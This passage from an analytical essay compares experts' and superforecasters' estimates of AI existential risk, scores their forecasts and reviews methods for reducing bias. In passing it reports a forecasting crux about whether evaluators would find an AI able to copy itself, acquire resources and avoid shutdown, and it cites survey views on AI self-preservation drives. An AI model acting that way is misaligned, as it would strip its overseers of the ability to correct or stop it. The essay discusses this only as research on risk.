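Critics could say the XPT gave participants too many questions and too little time for each. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed this with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 that was entirely about AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective-altruist community suggested the worried participants.

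The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the huge gap between their estimates is partly a result of selection and doesn't show how far apart a typical AI expert and a typical superforecaster are. The XPT's eightfold gap is a better guide to that, despite its sampling problems.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic initially put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried expert put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them were responding more to the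 news than to the sceptics, and gave as a reason the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

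The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%. If there were no such finding, the worried group would become less worried. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%.

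The 5% figure is less surprising than it sounds. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The institute gives the example of someone at 25% who sees a 20% chance that an event will happen. She would move to 6.2% if it did and to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. So neither side can expect its own estimate to move, on average, towards the other's. The gap narrows on average only because the two sides disagree about what will happen or how to interpret it. The 5% also applies to one question at a time. Nobody knows how much several questions together would explain, because the institute did not measure how the answers depend on one another.

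The groups were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They also gave similar chances that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 from the worried group and 2450 from the sceptics.

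Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing. That seems right, but the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, including AI halving the population or making people very unhappy, so the agreement could come from the longer period or the broader definition. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is 19 times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. They must expect most of the danger to come later, or most of the bad outcomes to leave humanity alive and able to recover, or both.

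The two sides also relied on different historical precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within decades unlikely. The worried group thought of the many large mammals that went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Both are base rates, and a forecaster's estimate depends mostly on which one they choose. Extinction has few precedents if AI is treated as another technology but many if it is treated as another species, and counting past cases can't show which comparison is right.

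Each group said it would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would infer that their peers had learned something new, but social pressure would lead people to give the same answer.

### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

Worried experts often say that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Severin Field tested part of this claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied.

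Many of the AI experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew this term better were less likely to agree that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

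Field concludes that unfamiliarity correlates strongly with lower concern, but the correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Even that 5% may come from a few people. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven of them. They were far more worried than everyone else. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence about two points higher than the others did on the five-point scale, they would produce a correlation close to −0.2 by themselves, even if knowing the term made no difference to how worried anyone else was.

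Even a stronger correlation could mean either that reading the arguments makes people worried or that people read them because they are already worried, as may be true of the ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk. Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of understanding. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term describes.

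An experiment within the survey could have separated the two explanations. Field randomly gave people one of four short passages to read, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then asked them about the same statements again. If ignorance keeps people calm, the warnings should have made them more worried. Views shifted slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading can't teach people much, so the result is weak evidence either way.

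Field found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could also accuse them of ignorance and say that they fear AI because they don't work with it.

### Disagreement inside each group

Comparing experts with superforecasters hides how much people within each group disagreed. Most of the XPT's AI experts gave probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, a range far wider than the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians. If the superforecasters' answers were spread as widely around their median of 0.38%, a randomly chosen superforecaster would give a higher probability than a randomly chosen expert about a quarter of the time.

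People's careers don't neatly predict their views either. In Field's survey, safety researchers rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But a rough calculation from his averages suggests that career accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in answers. The rest is disagreement between people who do the same kind of work, which a shared employer or community can't explain.

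The probabilities may also exaggerate how much the two groups disagree about what to do. The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded, since they put nuclear war first when they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Some of them may also have been about as worried as the experts but given lower probabilities. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

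The gap between the medians, the failure to converge and the extreme long-range forecasts could all come from bias, but they could equally come from people weighing thin evidence differently. The XPT participants also made some smaller but definite mistakes. Some gave probabilities that contradicted each other, and the participants most worried about AI misjudged what everyone else believed. This misjudgment is the best sign of bias in the tournament, and it suggests that the most worried participants' estimates may be too high. It doesn't show by how much, or whether the superforecasters' estimates are too low.

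## Does knowing more about AI make a forecaster more accurate?

The AI experts in the XPT knew more about AI than the superforecasters. If that made them better at forecasting AI, their 3% estimate of extinction risk deserves more weight than the superforecasters' 0.38%. We can't score those two estimates, but the same people also made forecasts we can now check, such as whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at a mathematics competition.

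### When experience produces good judgement

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but when researchers went through particular cases with them, they identified a range of warning signs the nurses were using, some missing from the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) contrasts these nurses with the young Kahneman, who assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

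Kahneman had long studied the failures of intuitive judgement, and Klein had long studied its successes. They agreed that experience produces reliable intuition only when the environment is regular enough to contain useful clues and people have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions. An expert's confidence is weak evidence that those conditions were met, because people also feel sure when their evidence is thin but consistent.

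One person can meet the conditions for some tasks but not others. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it.

AI researchers are probably better at some forecasts than others, depending on how much practice and feedback they get. A researcher who guesses how a small training run will turn out may learn the answer within days, and can make many such guesses in a year. Guessing next year's score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, is harder to practise, but forecasters usually have a trend to work from and get an answer within a year. Someone who predicts when AI will match human workers may wait decades for feedback.

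Estimates of extinction meet neither condition. There are no past AI catastrophes to show which warning signs matter, and years without one provide very little feedback. Someone who puts the risk at 20% by 2100, spread evenly, expects about a 0.3% chance in any one year. A year without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence against her estimate, though a sceptic may feel that each such year proves him right.

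### Political experts and the Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Specialists forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than experts from other fields. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, approaching chance at about five years.

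Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would surely have gone differently, but nobody can say how.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, suggest a more hopeful explanation. Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice, and no prompt feedback. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, tried to give volunteers all four in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Over three seasons of about nine months each, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events. On average, they were overconfident by only 3 percentage points. The project called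 its most accurate forecasters superforecasters.

This record shows that people without special access or credentials can be well calibrated over months. In the XPT, superforecasters had to look 78 years ahead, about a hundred times the length of one of those seasons.

More knowledge can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Moore and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which psychologists learned more and more about a patient's life. The psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not keep up. The same may happen to an AI expert who reads another hundred papers on AI risk, and that expert would have no known outcome to check an estimate against.

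### A spreadsheet error about AI experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, which suggested that expertise did not help with this question.

That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

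Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though each is small. The table doesn't show which group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it, so the first row may reflect selection more than knowledge.

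Sotala argues that the other evidence against the experts still holds. Their predictions often differed by fifty years, and many of the older ones had already failed. Such wide disagreement means that most of the experts were wrong, but it doesn't show whether they were more accurate than other people.

The 2012 analysis also tested two theories about forecasters' motives. One was that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, which gives the theory little support. The other was that experts put AI 15 to 25 years away because that is soon enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong before their careers end. About a third of the 62 supposedly expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Career incentives could explain this, but so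 could a habit of saying "twenty years" to mean "not soon".

### Scoring the XPT's forecasts

The XPT offers a fairer comparison because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-range questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

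Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute checked what probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
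| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

To compare such forecasts, researchers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Under the squared-error rule, someone who gives an event a probability of *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *p*, her expected loss is

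*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic rule also rewards honesty. Its penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

| Olympiad forecast | Squared error, gold | Squared error, no gold | Log penalty, gold | Log penalty, no gold |
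|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.02 |

AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. The two groups have similar scores under the squared-error rule. Under the logarithmic rule, their scores differ by about 1.3 points because the experts had given the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

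We can't tell from one surprise like this which group forecasts better. If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters would have come out ahead by about 0.07 points on the logarithmic rule. They would need about 20 such non-events to make up for this one event, but a group that correctly rates events as unlikely will see many of them. If a forecaster gave 38 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each, and every probability was correct, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one happened. People also talk about the Olympiad question because its result was surprising, so it isn't representative of the 38.

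All four outcomes probably happened because language models improved faster than expected, so adding the three benchmarks provides less new evidence than it seems to. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The climate questions give another reason for caution. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which put them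 closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate technology. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such methods. Earlier research on experts found a similar pattern. Kahneman and Klein describe how the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians with simple formulas in about 20 studies in 1954 and found that the formulas were more accurate almost every time.

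### Other forecasts of AI progress

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began running contests to forecast AI benchmarks in 2021. The best system scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, a score the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Accounts of the contests agree that most forecasts were too low but differ on whose were worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters were furthest off and still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two papers could describe different years or different experts, so the contests are weak evidence that either group is more accurate.

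*The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes a poor forecast by machine-learning researchers. In AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey, they expected that AI would take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has continued to underestimate progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026).

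This miss was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was also for the highest score by any model, which luck can easily raise. If four models each had a 20% chance of solving each problem, independently, at least one of them would have about an even chance of solving five or more. Still, the experts could have allowed for that luck in their forecasts.

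The next example rests on more problems. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which took the record most of the way to the expert and superforecaster medians with more than seven months of the year left.

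Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts say 2030. Both groups also rated, on a ten-point scale, the effect they expect AI to have on society by 2040. Over nine months, the superforecasters raised their rating about twice as much as the experts did, starting lower and ending close to the experts' answer. Knowing less about AI at the start doesn't seem to have stopped them from learning from new evidence.

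These results cover individual questions, and the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so we can't use them to determine how much technical knowledge helps. They do suggest a consistent tendency to underestimate AI's abilities, so forecasters who repeatedly revise their estimates upwards should examine why they didn't start with higher ones.

People already worried about AI have made more accurate forecasts on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

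| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
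| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two of the four benchmarks, too high on one and too low on another, so their worry about AI did not make them consistently overestimate its progress. However, the survey had no comparison group of less worried forecasters. Forecasters who expected human-level machines soon were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

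Their revenue forecast may be an example of anchoring. The survey showed them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date figure would have been $6.4 billion. The more optimistic forecasters might have tripled that to $19.2 billion, which is still far below actual revenue. The old number probably lowered their forecasts, but the companies' exceptionally fast growth accounts for most of the error.

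They also expected about three times as many Americans to rank technology as the country's top problem as actually did. The XPT participants most worried about AI made a similar mistake about other people's forecasts.

### Should accuracy about AI progress make us trust a risk estimate?

There is a good argument for giving some weight to a forecaster's record on AI progress. Superintelligent AI has to be built before it can cause extinction, so a forecaster who keeps underestimating progress probably gives too low a probability to the early steps towards catastrophe. Some XPT superforecasters were sceptical about extinction partly because AI had so often fallen short of what people promised. AI has since exceeded their forecasts on all four outcomes above, which should weaken that reason.

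But AI risk depends on more than how fast AI improves. Almost all of the disagreement between Ord, Carlsmith and Fodor, for example, was about what would happen after advanced AI arrived. If Fodor and Ord became certain that it would arrive, Fodor's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, and Ord's from 10% to 20%. Better forecasts of progress would therefore resolve little of their disagreement.

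This calculation assumes that the danger is the same whenever advanced AI arrives. The danger may be greater if AI arrives quickly, because people would have less time to make it safe. The institute's panel of experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If they are right, a forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress could get the risk wrong by much more than a factor of two.

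In the XPT, the only direct test so far, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither the more worried nor the less worried participants can claim the better record. But the test could easily have missed a real connection, because the 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI, and participants with nearly equal skill will differ in accuracy mainly by luck.

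More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A longer record would show who understands the pace of AI better. It would be weaker evidence on whether advanced AI would want to harm people or could be stopped if it did, which is where the people with the highest and lowest estimates disagree.

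### Accuracy is different from freedom from bias

Two groups can be equally accurate but differently biased. If a group's forecasts have a shared bias of *b* and a scatter (standard deviation) of *s*, their average squared error is *b*² + *s*². A bias of 3 points with a scatter of 4 gives an average squared error of 25, the same as a bias of 4 with a scatter of 3. The XPT's experts and superforecasters could likewise have matched each other in accuracy while having different biases.

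Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Stories about superhuman machines, or a career that benefits from hype, would probably push forecasts too high, so neither seems to have been the strongest influence on these forecasters. Staying too close to current scores could explain the errors about AI, but not those on the climate questions, where participants in the same tournament expected too much change. Low forecasts of progress also don't show that the same people's estimates of extinction are too low, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how dangerous it would be.

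General intelligence does not seem to help people notice their own biases either. Most people think others are more biased than they are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked students how prone they and other people were to several well-known biases, including anchoring. Students with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other students'. Their view of themselves may have been partly justified, since people with higher cognitive ability do avoid certain errors more often, but they showed no sign of judging their own biases more accurately.

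Training in the relevant subject doesn't guarantee protection against bias. Kahneman and Klein describe a study from around 1970 in which Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various experiments. The statisticians relied on intuition and broke rules they certainly knew. An AI expert who has read about availability and anchoring could still show both biases when estimating risk.

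Admitting to bias does not remove it. In West's study, students who thought they were at least as biased as other people were no better at avoiding the biases than students who thought they were less biased. An expert who warns that her salary could bias her, as Mary Phuong did, may be just as biased as a colleague who has never thought about it.

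## Which methods reduce these biases?

Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. In experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in 1996, an anchor still shifted people's answers after they were told which direction it would shift them, and offering a prize for the best estimate did not help either. Some methods that change how people reach an answer have worked better, but researchers have tried few of them on AI-risk estimates.

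### Considering the opposite

In an experiment reported in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), a man took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers to be valued. He told some of them that he had thought of 2,800 German marks and the rest that he had thought of 5,000. Half of the experts had to give reasons against his price before they named their own.

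| | Average after 2,800 marks | Average after 5,000 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Arguing against the anchor cut the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates by two-thirds, which corresponds to a drop in the anchoring index from about 0.47 to 0.16. If it worked as well for AI risk, the estimates of experts who had considered 1% and those who had considered 20% would end up about 3 percentage points apart instead of 9.

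The method may be less powerful than this suggests. The man prompted the counterarguments by saying that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low), so the experts asked for counterarguments also heard a second opinion that the others didn't. In a follow-up, 31 students estimated probabilities such as Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election. Listing arguments moved their answers in the direction of the arguments, but the gap between answers given after high and low anchors did not shrink significantly.

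Listing arguments seems to shift an estimate whether or not an anchor has distorted it, and Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that it could make an accurate judgement less accurate. An AI expert rarely knows which numbers have influenced her, so it would be safer for her to list reasons both why her estimate might be too high and why it might be too low. This might also reduce availability bias by reminding her of outcomes she had overlooked. No one seems to have tested this method on AI-risk estimates.

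### Forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of online training. One course taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared the volunteers' accuracy using Brier scores, a squared-error measure that here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Among first-year volunteers who worked alone, those who took this course scored 0.40 on forecasts made in a question's first week, and the untrained scored 0.44. In a question's last week, the scores were 0.29 and 0.31.

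A 6–9% improvement is good for 45 minutes' work, but it doesn't show that the training reduced availability or anchoring, because the course covered many errors at once and the score measures total error. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the result is also weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

Mistakes about very small probabilities barely affect Brier scores. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.0002 points, and someone who gave it 0.01% loses almost nothing. A course judged by Brier scores could therefore look successful even if it left people unable to tell these probabilities apart. Tetlock and his co-authors have proposed exercises in simulated worlds where forecasters could practise with probabilities below 1%, which would suit AI risk better.

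### Asking in several ways

Because the answer format changed the college graduates' estimates so much, careful researchers would ask for the same risk in both percentages and odds, and randomly vary which reference examples people see. This reveals a bias but doesn't remove it. An expert who answers 5% and then 1 in 10,000 needs to look at both answers and decide which she believes. If the researchers average them for her, they get 2.5% with an arithmetic mean or 0.22% with a geometric mean.

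Some question formats also measure forecasting skill more consistently. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the rouble's exchange rate. People gave either probabilities for fixed ranges or the values that matched fixed probabilities. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last rounds was 0.26 when they gave probabilities and 0.58 when they gave values. Asking for values is therefore better for finding good forecasters, although some people gave them in an impossible order, and a consistent measure can still be biased.

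### Private estimates before discussion

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, often over several rounds. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi groups outperformed a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies, did worse in two, and tied in two. Delphi groups outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two.

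The IDEA procedure adds a discussion. Its name stands for its four steps.

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone, then privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes is meant to stop people from settling on the first number they think of.
2. Discuss: the group sees everyone's estimates without names. A facilitator asks for the reasoning behind the highest and lowest, and sorts out different readings of the question. Nobody has to agree.
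3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator averages the second answers.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and second answers were generally better than first ones. However, everyone took part in the discussion, so the improvement could partly come from answering a second time.

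Never letting experts see each other's estimates would probably make them less accurate. In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts had a first-week score of 0.36 (lower is better), compared with 0.40 for those who couldn't. IDEA keeps this benefit and also records each expert's estimate before they see the others'.

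The XPT and the 272-expert study of AI risks both collected estimates over repeated rounds, but XPT participants could read famous estimates before giving their first. Leaving those numbers out of the background material would have no downside. Experts could still remember numbers they already knew, so a survey should also ask which estimates they remember.

### Weighting experts by their record

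Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, an expert names values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Her calibration score is

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

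where *N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ are those four percentages, *s*ᵢ are the shares of true answers that fell in each interval, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. Her weight is *C* multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, and it becomes zero if *C* is too low.

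The score drops sharply when experts are overconfident. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect two true answers to fall outside her 5–95% ranges. She scores 1 if the answers fall in exactly the expected proportions, about 0.10 if six fall outside, three on each side, and about 0.0001 if ten do.

Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. They weighted experts by their performance on some of the questions and tested the weights on the rest. In 26 studies, the performance-weighted forecasts beat the equally weighted ones on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the experts' ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration alone was slightly worse.

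For AI risk, the choice of test questions could determine whose estimates get the most weight. In the XPT, experts would have gained weight from questions about AI benchmarks, and superforecasters from questions about hydrogen and carbon removal. Neither set tests whether someone understands what superhuman AI would do. I would use the weights only for the chance that advanced AI arrives by a given date, where benchmark forecasts are relevant, and weight experts equally on what happens afterwards. Cooke's method also needs adapting, because he designed it for uncertain quantities and an AI-risk estimate is a single probability. No one appears to have used it to combine estimates of extinction from AI.

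### Disclosure and anonymity

Asking experts to disclose their financial interests can make their advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, after seeing them for about ten seconds. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

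| What advisers earned money for | Advisers' private estimate | Their advice | Guessers' estimate | Guessers' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their errors grew. Their average guess came close to the truth only because students tended to undervalue the jars. The advisers' private estimates hardly differed between the groups, so the exaggeration was mostly strategic, and the experiment provides little evidence about how disclosure affects motivated reasoning.

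A later replication with house prices again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but other experiments had different results. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where people think clients should come first, and increase it where they expect self-interest. *Disclosing advisor’s interests neither helps nor hurts* reports an experiment in which deceptive advice was as common with disclosure as without it. It would be more useful for AI risk experts to report their shares, grants and employers confidentially to survey researchers, who could then compare groups.

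Anonymity, which ESPAI already offers, removes most of the reason for strategic reporting, but it can't correct sincerely held beliefs. The hired advisers, for example, favoured their clients even in valuations that only the experimenters saw.

### Paying experts to predict each other

Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the outcome may be extinction, because no one could be paid afterward. A forecaster who expects extinction could take money now and repay it with interest if humanity survives, but the terms he accepted would depend on how badly he needed cash as well as on his estimate of the risk. Larger rewards also did little to reduce bias in most of the experiments on motivated reasoning.

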